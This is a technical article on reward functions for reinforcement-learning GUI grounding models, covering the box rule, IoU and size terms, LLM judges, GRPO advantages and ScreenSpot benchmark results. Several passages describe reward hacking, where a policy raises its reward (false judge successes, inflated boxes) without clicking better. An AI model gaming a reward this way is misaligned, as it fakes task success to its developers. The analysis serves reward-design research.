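# Rule-based, learned and LLM-judge rewards for GUI grounding

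## GUI grounding and the three ways to reward it

Graphical user interface (GUI) grounding is the task of finding the point on a screenshot that a written instruction refers to. The model outputs that point as coordinates for a mouse click. GUI agents, the AI systems that operate software on someone's behalf, need this skill every time they use the mouse, and they can fail even a perfectly planned task by clicking in the wrong place.

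Developers first trained grounding models by supervised fine-tuning on screenshots labeled with the correct answers. Since 2025 many have added reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a hand-written rule, a learned reward function, or a general-purpose model prompted to judge the answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned kind as a middle ground between the other two. This claim is hard to check because its terms are loosely defined.

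*GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper on a grounding model, gives "switch to weekly view in the calendar" as a typical instruction. Suppose the calendar's toolbar has buttons for Day, Week and Month side by side, and the Week button runs from x = 1,200 to x = 1,250. A click at x = 1,225 hits the middle of the Week button, but a click at x = 1,253, just past its right edge, opens the monthly view because the operating system passes a click to whatever lies under the pointer.

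Targets can also be much smaller than a 50-pixel-wide button. Hu and colleagues note that they can span fewer than 10 × 10 pixels in high-resolution interfaces. On a 5120 × 2880 screen, that is less than one pixel in 140,000, and even rounding starts to matter. *POINTS-GUI-G* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a grounding model from Tencent's WeChat group, expresses coordinates as fractions of the screen with three decimals. Changing the last decimal by one moves the click about five pixels horizontally on such a screen, half the width of a 10-pixel target.

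### The ScreenSpot benchmarks

Most papers measure grounding on three related test sets. *SeeClick* (2024) introduced the first, ScreenSpot. Its annotators collected screens from commonly used apps and websites, wrote an instruction for each target element and drew a box around the element. *Iris* (2024) reports that ScreenSpot has 610 screenshots and 1,272 instructions, of which 502 are for phones, 334 for desktops and 436 for the web. Some targets are text and others are icons, which are harder to find. ScreenSpot-v2 corrects wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions in the original. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correction affected 11.3% of the samples.

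*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) mainly tests grounding in professional software, such as programs for engineering design, video production and data analysis, but also includes some office and operating-system tasks. It has 1,581 tasks from 23 applications. Its screenshots reach 5120 × 2880 pixels, whereas most of those in ScreenSpot-v2 stay below 2560 × 1440, as *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports. That paper also counts slightly fewer tasks in both benchmarks (1,269 in ScreenSpot-v2 and 1,555 in ScreenSpot-Pro), so scores from different papers may not be based on exactly the same tasks.

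All three benchmarks count a click as correct if it falls inside the annotated box, and the score is the percentage of correct clicks.

The strongest open grounding models that Yuan and colleagues tested score between 93 and 96% on ScreenSpot-v2, which leaves little room for improvement. Across 29 recent papers, they found a median gap of 1.15 points between a new model and the best earlier one of its size, or about 15 clicks out of 1,272. Repeating the training with a different random seed can move the score by up to 2.6 points, so a one-point lead on this benchmark is weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

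Scores vary much more on ScreenSpot-Pro. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024, scores 0.8% in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% without tools, and *GroundAnything* (2026), a paper on locating objects in images, reports 93.17% for the same model. For the newest Claude models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page instead reports results on whole computer tasks, with 89.3% on the OSWorld 2.1 benchmark.

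Smaller models have also improved, partly by zooming in before they answer. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results in which models with 8 billion parameters reach about 80% this way. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes another focusing method, which raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-VL on icons in engineering software from 14.1% to 40.6%. Part of the difficulty is therefore seeing small things at all, and a better reward may do little about that. Zhao and colleagues also gained over 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro by changing the image resolution limits in training and testing. *BiGrounder* (2026), which trains small grounding models on instructions as well as locations, reports 66.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters.

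| System | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | – | 92.7 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 with cropping | – | 87.9 | *MHVF* |
| Claude Fable 5 (run with fewer safeguards) | – | 87.3 | OpenAI |
| KV-Ground-8B with the DART method | – | 80.9 | *MHVF* |
| GroundAnything | 95.6 | 76.0 | *GroundAnything* |
| BiGrounder-4B | – | 66.6 | *BiGrounder* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 95.2 | 64.5 | *BiGrounder* |
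| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.7 | 59.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| InfiGUI-G1-7B | 93.5 | 51.9 | Zhao and colleagues |
| GUI-G²-7B | 93.3 | 47.5 | Zhao and colleagues |

The last two rows are the survey's main examples of learned rewards. Both are 7-billion-parameter models from 2025 that score more than 40 points below the frontier on ScreenSpot-Pro. Experiments on them can show whether one reward trains a given model better than another, but not whether the choice of reward would matter as much for a model that already hits nine targets in ten.

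### How GRPO turns scores into training

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It grades each answer against other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a separate model to predict how good an answer should be. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it is called a rollout. Training has four steps for each task.

1. The policy reads a screenshot and an instruction and samples a group of G rollouts. Sampling involves chance, so the clicks differ. Zhao and colleagues found that G = 8 gave the best balance between results and cost.
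2. The reward function gives each rollout a score R. Under the box rule, the hand-written reward that most of these models use, R is 1 if the click falls inside the annotated box and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout stands above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

4. An update to the policy makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.

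The update works on tokens, the small pieces of text in which a language model writes its answer (here, mostly the digits of the coordinates). For each token the algorithm takes the ratio r of its new probability to its old one, and training maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\left(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

The clip function limits r to a narrow band around 1. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by the fraction ε, raising it further does not increase the objective. The same applies to lowering a penalised token's probability. This limits how much one lucky group can change the policy.

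If one click in a group of eight rollouts hits the box, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The hit gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each miss gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation gives 2.47 and −0.35.) The hit's advantage is thus seven times as large in magnitude as each miss's. With four hits and four misses, each hit gets +1 and each miss gets −1.

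If all eight clicks hit, or all eight miss, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal. To avoid using compute on such groups, Zhao and colleagues first run the model eight times on each task and keep only tasks with a pass rate between 0 and 75%.

The formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so the absolute size of a reward drops out, which affects every reward design. Consider a dense reward, one that varies continuously with the quality of the answer, and a group of eight clicks that all miss. If seven score 0.1 and the closest scores 0.4, the closest miss gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a hit among seven misses would get. Dense rewards are attractive because the policy can learn from a group without a single hit. The danger is that arbitrary differences in score are scaled up too. If a judge gives one click 0.51 and the others 0.50 for no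 good reason, that click also gets an advantage of 2.65.

### Rules, learned rewards and judges

Hu and colleagues sort the rewards for GUI agents into three families. Rule-based rewards use structured information about the interface, such as the boxes around its elements or the code behind a web page, in "explicit scoring functions without learned models". The box rule is the simplest case. LLM judges are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) prompted to assess whether an agent's actions succeeded. The survey assigns them to tasks too ambiguous for a fixed formula. Learned rewards are "parameterized and optimized alongside the policy". Read literally, this requires the reward function to have adjustable numbers that change while the policy trains.

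The survey arranges the three families in a pyramid that trades accuracy for generality toward the top. Rules form the base and offer precision. Learned rewards sit in the middle and provide dense signals. LLM judges are at the top and can handle a broad range of tasks, but they may hallucinate successes that never took place. The paper's list of contributions gives a different order, with judges in the middle and learned rewards at the top.

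The claim is that learned rewards, the middle tier, are "more flexible than hand-crafted rules, more sample-efficient than LLM judges", and that within GUI work they "have been most impactful for spatial grounding", because there "the geometry of the interface provides a natural inductive bias". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that steers it towards some solutions. Here it would be something like assuming that a click near the centre of a button is better than one far away.

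Hu and colleagues give no experiment to support the comparison with judges, and they don't define sample efficiency for a reward. The survey's closest definition is of data efficiency, "the policy improvement per environment interaction". That suits an agent working in live software, but grounding models usually train on stored screenshots, so there are no environment interactions to count.

The survey's examples also seem to fit its definition of learned rewards poorly. The two GUI systems it lists as examples, GUI-G² and InfiGUI-G1, also appear in the section on rules, and both rewards look like fixed formulas. WebRL, a system for web tasks, trains its reward model on the policy's own recent attempts, which is close to the definition, but the survey discusses it under LLM judges.

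A geometric reward applies a formula to the position, distance or size of boxes and points. A trained reward comes from a model fitted to examples of good and bad answers. The survey's label covers trained rewards and some geometric ones, but there is no reason to expect the two kinds to require the same resources or fail in the same way.

### Four criteria that an experiment could settle

The survey compares rewards on flexibility and sample efficiency, and its pyramid adds hallucination and generality. These four criteria mean little until it is clear what would count as evidence for them.

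Flexibility is how easily a reward adapts to new targets. Suppose a policy trained on large phone buttons must now click tiny icons in an engineering program. The reward may grade those clicks sensibly without any changes, or someone may first have to change a constant in a formula or add several thousand training examples.

Sample efficiency needs splitting into three quantities, because a reward can do well on one and badly on another:

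- The number of human labels, including any that went into training the reward itself.
- The number of rollouts the policy needs to reach a given accuracy.
- The cost of producing one score.

The box rule needs a box for every training task, but scoring a rollout then takes only four numerical comparisons. An LLM judge needs no box, but it has to run a large model for every rollout. *BiGrounder* used 10,000 samples for reinforcement learning in one set of experiments. With groups of eight rollouts per task, one pass over that many tasks would require 80,000 judge calls. "More sample-efficient" could therefore mean needing fewer labels or less compute.

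Human labels should be counted carefully, because not every box comes from a person. Some datasets take boxes from web page code and others from a model's annotations, though Zhao and colleagues found significant noise in both. They also had a language model write the code for imitation professional programs and read the elements' positions from that code, so the box rule needs no human labels for these synthetic screens.

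Hallucination risk is the chance that a reward credits something that did not happen. For a reward of 0 or 1, it is the share of failed clicks that score 1. Measuring it takes an independent check, such as running the click in the real program or asking a person who can't see the score. A dense reward gives failed clicks partial credit by design, so the error to look for is a failed click that outscores a successful one in the same group. Such errors have a large effect in GRPO. If one of eight failed clicks in a group is wrongly scored as a success, it receives the full advantage of 2.65, and training makes that click more likely. If the false successes follow a pattern, the policy can learn to produce them, raising its reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

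Generality is the range of tasks that a reward can score. It is distinct from flexibility, and a reward can have much of one and little of the other. For example, a distance formula may adapt to buttons of any size on any screen but can't score a flight booking, where success depends on the final state of a website after dozens of actions. An LLM judge can at least try to score the booking, but that doesn't mean it can distinguish a click at x = 1,250 from one at x = 1,253.

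## Checking whether the click lands inside the annotated box

For a click (x, y) and an annotated box with corners (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the formula for the box rule is:

$$R_{\text{hit}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \le x \le x_2 \text{ and } y_1 \le y \le y_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two projects from the spring of 2025, UI-R1 and GUI-R1, helped to establish it in GUI training. Their models also scroll, type and open apps, so both projects add further checks. Lu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *UI-R1*, sum three scores of 0 or 1:

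$$R = R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{hit}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The type score is 1 if the model chose the right kind of action, such as a click instead of a scroll. The format score is 1 if the model put its reasoning and its final answer inside the required tags. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, add a check on typed text, which must match the reference text with an F1 score (a measure of overlap) above 0.5. They also weight the parts:

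$$R = \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta\,(R_{\text{type}} + R_{\text{hit}} + R_{\text{text}})$$

A low weight on format worked best. With a format weight of α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.75% on multi-step phone tasks, compared with 46.48% with the weights reversed. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, uses an even lower format weight of 0.1 in its rule-based baseline.

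The policy learns the format early. Once all eight rollouts in a group are well formed, the format score adds the same constant to each and no longer affects the advantage. Before that, it can reinforce wrong clicks. Suppose all eight clicks miss and one answer also lacks a closing tag. Under the UI-R1 sum, seven rollouts score 2 and the malformed one scores 1, so each of the seven wrong clicks gets an advantage of +0.38 and becomes slightly more likely. *VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the format check by the box rule, which gives all eight a score of 0.

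### What the rule needs

Anyone can recompute a score under the box rule and see why a rollout received it, since there is no reward model to train or interpret. Hu and colleagues call this "auditable feedback" and consider it the reason such rigid rules remain useful. The rule only compares the click with the box's four coordinates, which are fixed before training, so it can't misread the screenshot and hallucinate as an LLM judge can. However, those coordinates can be wrong, and some clicks outside a correctly drawn box still have the intended effect.

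The rule needs annotated boxes, which are not always available or accurate. An earlier version of *UI-R1* (2025) reports dropping all the click steps from AndroidControl, a dataset of phone tasks, because the element annotations were misaligned. The click examples came from the mobile part of ScreenSpot instead. ScreenSpot is also one of the paper's test sets, so the mobile scores of the resulting model, UI-R1-3B, are weak evidence of how well it handles new screens. The desktop and web scores are better evidence, and they also rose. After training on only 136 examples, accuracy increased from 43.2 to 73.3% on web icons and from 40.0 to 59.3% on desktop icons.

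### Three thousand examples against thirteen million

The main argument for the box rule is that it works with few training examples. Luo and colleagues report that GUI-R1, trained on 3,000 examples, outperforms OS-Atlas, a 2024 model fine-tuned on 13 million. GUI-R1 therefore used about 0.02% as much data. In Lu and colleagues' table of ScreenSpot-Pro results, GUI-R1-7B averages 31.3% and OS-Atlas-7B 18.9%. *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 91.9% on ScreenSpot-v2 after training on 5,200 examples. OS-Atlas-7B scores 84.1% on ScreenSpot-v2.

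Luo and colleagues selected their 3,000 examples from about 14 million labeled ones, including part of OS-Atlas's own training data. They had the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each example ten times, then discarded everything it always got right or always got wrong. Of the one-step items, 140,000 remained, and they drew 1,500 of these at random. The other 1,500 examples are steps from longer tasks. Only about 1% of the one-step items passed the filter, so finding 1,500 takes roughly 150,000 labeled items and 1.5 million model answers, even if the filtering stops as soon as there are enough.

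The comparison also doesn't account for the base model's existing GUI ability. GUI-R1 and GuirlVG both build on Qwen2.5-VL, which came out after OS-Atlas, and Kang and colleagues themselves note that such models are now pretrained on GUI data. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports 43.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro for the largest model in the family, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor of the same size. In Lu and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 19.3% before any GUI-R1 training, already matching OS-Atlas-7B.

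Even 19.3% may be too low a starting point. *GUI-Actor* reports 27.6% for the same untrained model, and *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists 29.0%. From those baselines, GUI-R1-7B gained two to four points instead of twelve. UI-R1-3B, at 17.8%, scores below the 23.9% and 25.9% that these two papers give for its untrained base model. Part of the reported gain may come from the model getting used to one particular prompt. This doesn't show that the training achieved nothing, because the trained models might also do better under a different test setup.

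The table shows what each project used and how much it changed its base model's score. The starting scores come from each project's own paper, except those for GUI-R1, which come from Lu and colleagues' table. UI-R1-E is a later variant of UI-R1 that learns to answer without written reasoning.

| Model | Training examples | Hardware | ScreenSpot-Pro before (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
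| UI-R1-3B | 136 | – | 11.8 | 17.8 |
| UI-R1-E-3B | 2,000 | – | 11.8 | 33.5 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 3,000, from a pool of 14 million | 8 A100 GPUs | 19.3 | 31.3 |
| GuirlVG-7B | 5,200 | 6 A100 GPUs | – | 36.1 |
| GUI-G1-3B | 17,000 | 4 H800 GPUs for 3 days | 23.9 | 37.1 |
| VISTA-8B | about 120,000 | – | 52.7 | 65.8 |

A better test of the reward is to train the same base model on the same examples by supervised fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues did this with their 3,000 examples. By the averages in Lu and colleagues' table, the supervised 7B model reached 20.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, more than ten points below GUI-R1-7B. The difference is large, but the supervised model went through the data once and GUI-R1 nine times. Lu and colleagues also report a supervised comparison on their own 2,000 examples, but its results for all twelve categories of ScreenSpot-Pro are identical to those in the GUI-R1 paper,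 for both model sizes, so it is probably the same experiment.

Kang and colleagues gave both methods 500 training steps, and at first reinforcement learning lost. On ScreenSpot the untrained model scored 72.6%, supervised fine-tuning brought it to 82.6% and reinforcement learning to 79.2%. This first attempt asked the model for a box and rewarded it if the intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box exceeded 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. After loosening the format check, which added 0.7 points, the team compared four rewards:

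| Model's answer | Reward | ScreenSpot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 79.9 |
| Box | IoU itself | 81.6 |
| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the target's center | 82.7 |
| Point | Box rule | 83.4 |

The box rule scored highest, but only 0.8 points above supervised fine-tuning. The rest of GuirlVG's gain, which brought it to 88.7%, came from other changes, mainly to the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. The supervised baseline did not get the same tuning. The team also chose its settings by their scores on ScreenSpot itself, and small changes in settings can affect the results substantially. Raising the group size from six to eight cut accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%, a drop as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four rewards.

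Training the final model took little compute. It used 5,200 examples with six rollouts each, or 31,200 rollouts in all. At the speed Kang and colleagues measured on six A6000 GPUs, the 1,300 steps would take about ten hours.

### Groups that teach nothing

Only groups with both hits and misses provide a training signal. If each rollout hits independently with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

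$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For groups of eight this gives:

| Chance that one rollout hits | All eight miss (%) | All eight hit (%) | Mixed group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.25 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 99.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 33.7 |

At p = 0.05, every rollout misses in two groups in three, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. It would take 59 rollouts per group to bring the share of all-miss groups below 5%. A policy that hits 95% of the time also learns nothing from two groups in three, because every rollout in them hits.

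Qiu and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of groups were mixed in ordinary GRPO training, a smaller share than the table suggests. They explain that answers are short strings of coordinates and that the policy often produces nearly the same string every time. The rollouts are therefore not independent attempts, and most screens end up as near-certain hits or misses. The 1% survival rate in GUI-R1's filter is consistent with this.

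The rule also can't distinguish between clicks in a group when they all hit or all miss. *UI-AGILE* (2025) criticizes it for scoring a click at an element's edge the same as one at its center. It also scores a near miss the same as a click on the wrong side of the screen. Dense rewards are meant to fix this, but the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on a family of GUI agents, states that they performed about as well as the box rule in its experiments, so the developers kept the simpler box rule.

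The usual remedy is to remove the useless items before training. Yuan and colleagues drop items that the base model hits in all eight attempts, and Zhou and colleagues drop those it always hits or always misses. Zhao and colleagues keep items with pass rates between 0 and 75%, so they also cut those with seven hits out of eight. Their wording is unclear about whether they keep items with no hits, but they probably remove them, since their stated purpose is to avoid groups without a gradient. That would leave items with one to six hits.

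A filter of this kind works only on average, because eight attempts are a small sample. An item with p = 0.05 has a 34% chance of producing at least one hit and passing the filter. When it comes up in training, there is still a 66% chance that all eight rollouts miss. The policy also changes as it learns, so an item that was suitably hard at the start may soon produce only hits. The filter also discards the hardest screens, from which the policy has most to learn, even though their boxes have already been annotated. Zhao and colleagues report consistent gains from their reinforcement learning stage, but their chart averages the effect over several models from each phase of development, so it doesn't isolate what the filter or the reward contributed.

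VISTA changes the screenshot instead. For 80% of training items, Qiu and colleagues take eight random crops of the screenshot, each 90% of its original width and height. Every crop contains the whole target, and they recalculate the target's box for each one. The policy answers once per crop, and GRPO compares the eight answers as one group.

The crops help because they change the correct answer. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the calendar's Week button, at x = 1,200 to 1,250, lies between 625 and 651 on the model's 0–1,000 coordinate scale. It lies between 694 and 723 in a crop that starts at the left edge of the screen, and between 583 and 612 in one that ends at the right edge. A policy that always gives the same answer can't hit the button in both crops.

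With this method, the share of mixed groups rose from under 5% to about 20%. The crops also made training less stable because the policy wrote coordinates in an invalid format more often. VISTA therefore adds the center of the annotated box to the group as a ninth answer and trains the policy to imitate it, but only if at least one of the eight rollouts hit the target. Without this condition, the correct answer would get an enormous advantage in an all-miss group, where the standard deviation is zero. When Qiu and colleagues removed the condition, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 64.3% to 57.8%.

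The gain in accuracy was modest. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the base model, supervised fine-tuning on VISTA's data reached 59.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and ordinary GRPO with the box rule reached 63.4%. Adding the crops gave 64.3%, and crops with the ninth answer gave 65.8%, with about 25% more training time. On three newer Qwen3.5 models, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Having four times as many useful groups thus added about one point by itself. Wasted groups use up compute, but they don't seem to be the main limit on how accurate these models become.

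### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

Some grounding models output a box and click on its center. Developers can use the box rule to reward the click, or they can reward the box for its overlap with the annotated box, measured as IoU. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 900 examples with each reward. With the box rule, accuracy rose, but the predicted boxes became smaller than the real elements and their overlap with the annotations fell later in training. With the IoU reward, overlap rose, but the boxes became too large and accuracy fell.

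For example, the two rewards can conflict on the Week button. Suppose two rollouts predict boxes of the correct height, one narrow (x = 1,215 to 1,235) and one wide (x = 1,200 to 1,310).

| Predicted box | Center | Box rule | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,215 to 1,235 | 1,225, on Week | 1 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| 1,200 to 1,310 | 1,255, on Month | 0 | 50/110 ≈ 0.45 |

IoU ranks the wide box higher although clicking its center opens the wrong view. If such pairs are common among the rollouts, GRPO with an IoU reward makes wide boxes more likely. The box rule checks only the center, so it doesn't reward small boxes directly. Zhou and colleagues argue that training still favors the smaller boxes among the rollouts because they tend to capture the core of the target better, so their centers land inside the annotated box more often.

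Zhou and colleagues call both effects reward hacking, but only the growth of the boxes clearly qualifies, because there the reward rises while the clicks get worse. Under the box rule, the clicks improve and only the outline of the predicted box becomes less accurate. This problem doesn't arise for a model that outputs a point. It matters if something else depends on the outline, as in *GUI-C$^2$* (2026), where a later refinement stage uses the predicted box. That system therefore adds IoU to the box rule, and *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) also combines the two.

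Zhou and colleagues found that one of the two rewards can still dominate when they are simply combined, so they added a third term for the size of the box:

$$R = R_{\text{hit}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{IoU}} + 0.125\,R_{\text{size}}$$

The size term is the harmonic mean of four scores, one for each edge of the box. Each score is 1 minus the distance between the predicted edge and the true one, as a fraction of the screen's width or height. Together the two extra terms can add at most 0.375, so a miss can never score higher than a hit.

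The size term is very lenient. If all four edges are off by a tenth of the screen, it is still 0.9. Used alone, it failed, and the model didn't even produce answers in the right format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it scores badly placed boxes too highly. Combined with the other two terms, it may do more than control size. When none of the eight boxes touches the target, the other terms are 0 for every rollout and only the size term differs. GRPO scales those small differences up until they count as much as large ones, so on hard items the term probably rewards getting closer to the target.

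In the paper's training curves, adding the size term improved both accuracy and overlap. The final model, GUI-G1-3B, scores 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro after one pass through 17,000 examples. It also answers without written reasoning and was trained with a modified GRPO that gives more weight to small targets, so these scores don't show how much the new reward contributed.

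## Grading a click by what it does

The box rule accepts clicks in only one place, but many interfaces offer the same action in several. For example, a list of code changes may link both the identifier and the short description of each change to the same page. If the annotated box surrounds the identifier, a click on the description scores 0 even though it carries out the instruction. Yuan and colleagues executed the clicks to measure how often this happens, and tested whether rewarding such clicks trains a better model.

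They call a click outcome-correct if it has the same outcome as clicking the target. Let s be the current state of the interface and o(s, p) the outcome of clicking point p. The target outcome o_b is the most common outcome among points inside the box b, ignoring points where a click does nothing. The outcome-equivalent region is the set of all points on the screen with that outcome:

$$E(s,b) = \{p : o(s,p) = o_b\}$$

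The box rule uses b in place of E. It rejects good clicks in E but outside b, and it accepts clicks on any part of b that doesn't respond. A click just past the edge of the calendar's Week button is wrong by either standard. But if the page also had a "Weekly view" link in a side menu, that link would be in E but outside b.

### How the probe executes a click

The measuring tool, which Yuan and colleagues call a probe, controls a Chromium browser with a window of 1280 × 720 pixels. It handles each point in five steps.

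1. It moves the pointer to the point, waits 120 milliseconds and records the page. Because this happens after the pointer arrives, highlighting under the pointer doesn't count as an outcome.
2. It clicks, then waits for any requests that the click triggers. The wait lasts at least 250 milliseconds and at most 1.5 seconds more.
3. During the wait, it blocks attempts to load a new page and requests that could change data on the server, but notes what they were. The site's data therefore stays the same for every click.
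4. It records the page again and assigns the first outcome that applies from a fixed list: a new page, a new window, a request to change data, a dialog box, a visible change, or no effect. Two clicks that load a new page have the same outcome if the address and the submitted form fields match.
5. If the click had any effect, it reloads the page before the next one.

The probe makes an outcome map of a whole page by clicking nine points inside every interactive element, one point just outside each of its edges, and a grid of points 48 pixels apart. This takes up to 1,500 clicks per page but needs no extra human labels.

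Yuan and colleagues rechecked points on two sites, and the probe gave the same outcome on the second visit for 97.9% of them on one site and 99.8% on the other. They also examined 30 cases in which the probe disagreed with the box rule and found two false alarms. In one, the Delete links for three different labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the probe treated them as the same action. A reward with this error would credit a click that leads to deleting the wrong label.

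### What the box rule gets wrong on live websites

Yuan and colleagues installed Gitea, a code-hosting web application, and a web shop built with Django Oscar. They counted a target and its box as mismatched if clicking another element had the same outcome, if at least 10% of the box did nothing, or if clicks just outside the box still worked. By this definition, 17.7% of 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of 1,224 on Oscar were mismatched. In most of these cases, another element had the same outcome, as with a product's picture and its title.

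They then executed the clicks of three grounding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Site | Model | Accuracy by box (%) | Accuracy by outcome (%) | Rejected clicks with the intended outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 20.5 |
| Gitea | GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 19.9 |
| Gitea | Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 17.6 |
| Oscar | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3 | 93.0 | 34.0 |
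| Oscar | GTA1-7B | 90.1 | 92.6 | 38.1 |
| Oscar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 92.3 | 29.7 |

About one in five rejected clicks on Gitea and one in three on Oscar had the right effect. The measured gains in accuracy may be slightly too low. On Gitea, UI-Venus made 130 good clicks outside the box, or 3.6% of all items, but its accuracy rose by only 2.0 points because some clicks inside the box had a different outcome when executed. The same happened to 1.9% of clicks at the exact center of the box, so most of these losses probably come from small changes in the pages between visits.

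In this test, however, most of the effect on Gitea comes from instructions that don't identify a single element. They follow a template, such as "Click the link '1.25.0'". For 193 of the 3,586 items, several elements match the text and have the same outcome, so a model can't know which one was annotated. These 193 items account for at least nine in ten of the good clicks that the box rule rejected. Among instructions whose text matched only one element, 2.8% of rejected clicks on Gitea had the intended outcome, compared with 16.4% on Oscar.

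Yuan and colleagues tested this further by having a language model rewrite each instruction as a task a user might give. With the rewritten instructions, 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar had the intended outcome, compared with 19.2% and 34.0% with the template. About three quarters of the effect thus remained on Gitea, and all of it on Oscar. For items whose original text matched only one element, the shares rose to 6.8% and 30.6%. The effect is therefore not limited to instructions that repeat an element's text.

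### What the box rule gets wrong on ScreenSpot-v2

Nobody can execute a click on a stored screenshot, so Yuan and colleagues judged the misses on ScreenSpot-v2 by eye. They collected clicks outside the box from 11 models, merged nearby ones and drew a random sample of 360, with the model names hidden. They judged that 22 would have the intended outcome and 321 would not, a rate of 6.4%, and left 17 undecided. Two independent reviewers checked 60 of the cases and agreed on 98.3%. That 6.4% rate is close to the upper limit of 6% that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*ConClick*, 2026) obtained from an LLM judge on other datasets.

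The share was 14.4% on web screenshots but about 1% on phone and desktop screenshots. Web pages often repeat a link or attach a clickable label to a control, while a phone or desktop control usually has one place to click.

Yuan and colleagues write that "the box is not wrong" and that the rule is incomplete. This fits 13 of the 22 clicks, which hit a second element with the same function. The other nine hit the target itself, but outside a box that covered only part of it. Better boxes would fix those. Badly drawn boxes are common in this benchmark. Annotators checked 500 of its items for *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), without knowing which benchmark the items came from, and found that 9.2% of the boxes were much too large, too small or out of place. Another 0.8% of items had ambiguous instructions, and 0.8% had a box on the wrong element.

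The box rule wrongly rejects a larger share of misses from the strongest models than from weaker ones. Among misses that involved at least one of the three larger models, 20.6% had the intended outcome, compared with 2.9% of those made only by 3-billion-parameter models. Correcting for this raises a model's score by 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B gains the most, rising from 93.4% to 95.2%, but that estimate is based on only 33 judged clicks, eight of which had the intended outcome.

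### Rewards that are only partially verifiable

The same gap could harm training. *GUI-Libra* describes such rewards as partially verifiable, because a score of 1 shows that the action was valid but a score of 0 does not show that it was invalid. Suppose four of eight rollouts click the annotated link and four click a duplicate. All eight follow the instruction, but the clicks on the duplicate get an advantage of −1, so GRPO makes them less likely.

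*GUI-Libra* is mainly about multi-step tasks, where an agent can often make progress in several ways but the training data records only one. In *MobiBench* (2025), a benchmark of phone tasks, annotators marked 12,339 valid actions on 4,173 screenshots, or about three per screen.

*GUI-Libra* derives a lower bound on the probability J that an agent completes a whole task:

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

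H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the policy takes the recorded action, and η is the average probability that it takes a valid action the data doesn't record. C measures how much more often the policy reaches certain screens than the recorded demonstrations did, and equals 1 if there is no difference. The bound assumes that every failed task contains at least one invalid action.

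With C = 1 and M = 0.9, increasing η from 0 to 0.05 raises the guaranteed success rate from 0% to 50% for a ten-step task, but only from 90% to 95% for a single click. The valid actions that the reward misses therefore matter much more in long tasks than in grounding.

*GUI-Libra* proposes two changes to GRPO. One is a KL penalty (named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The other multiplies every negative advantage by

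$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa \hat{p},\ 1)$$

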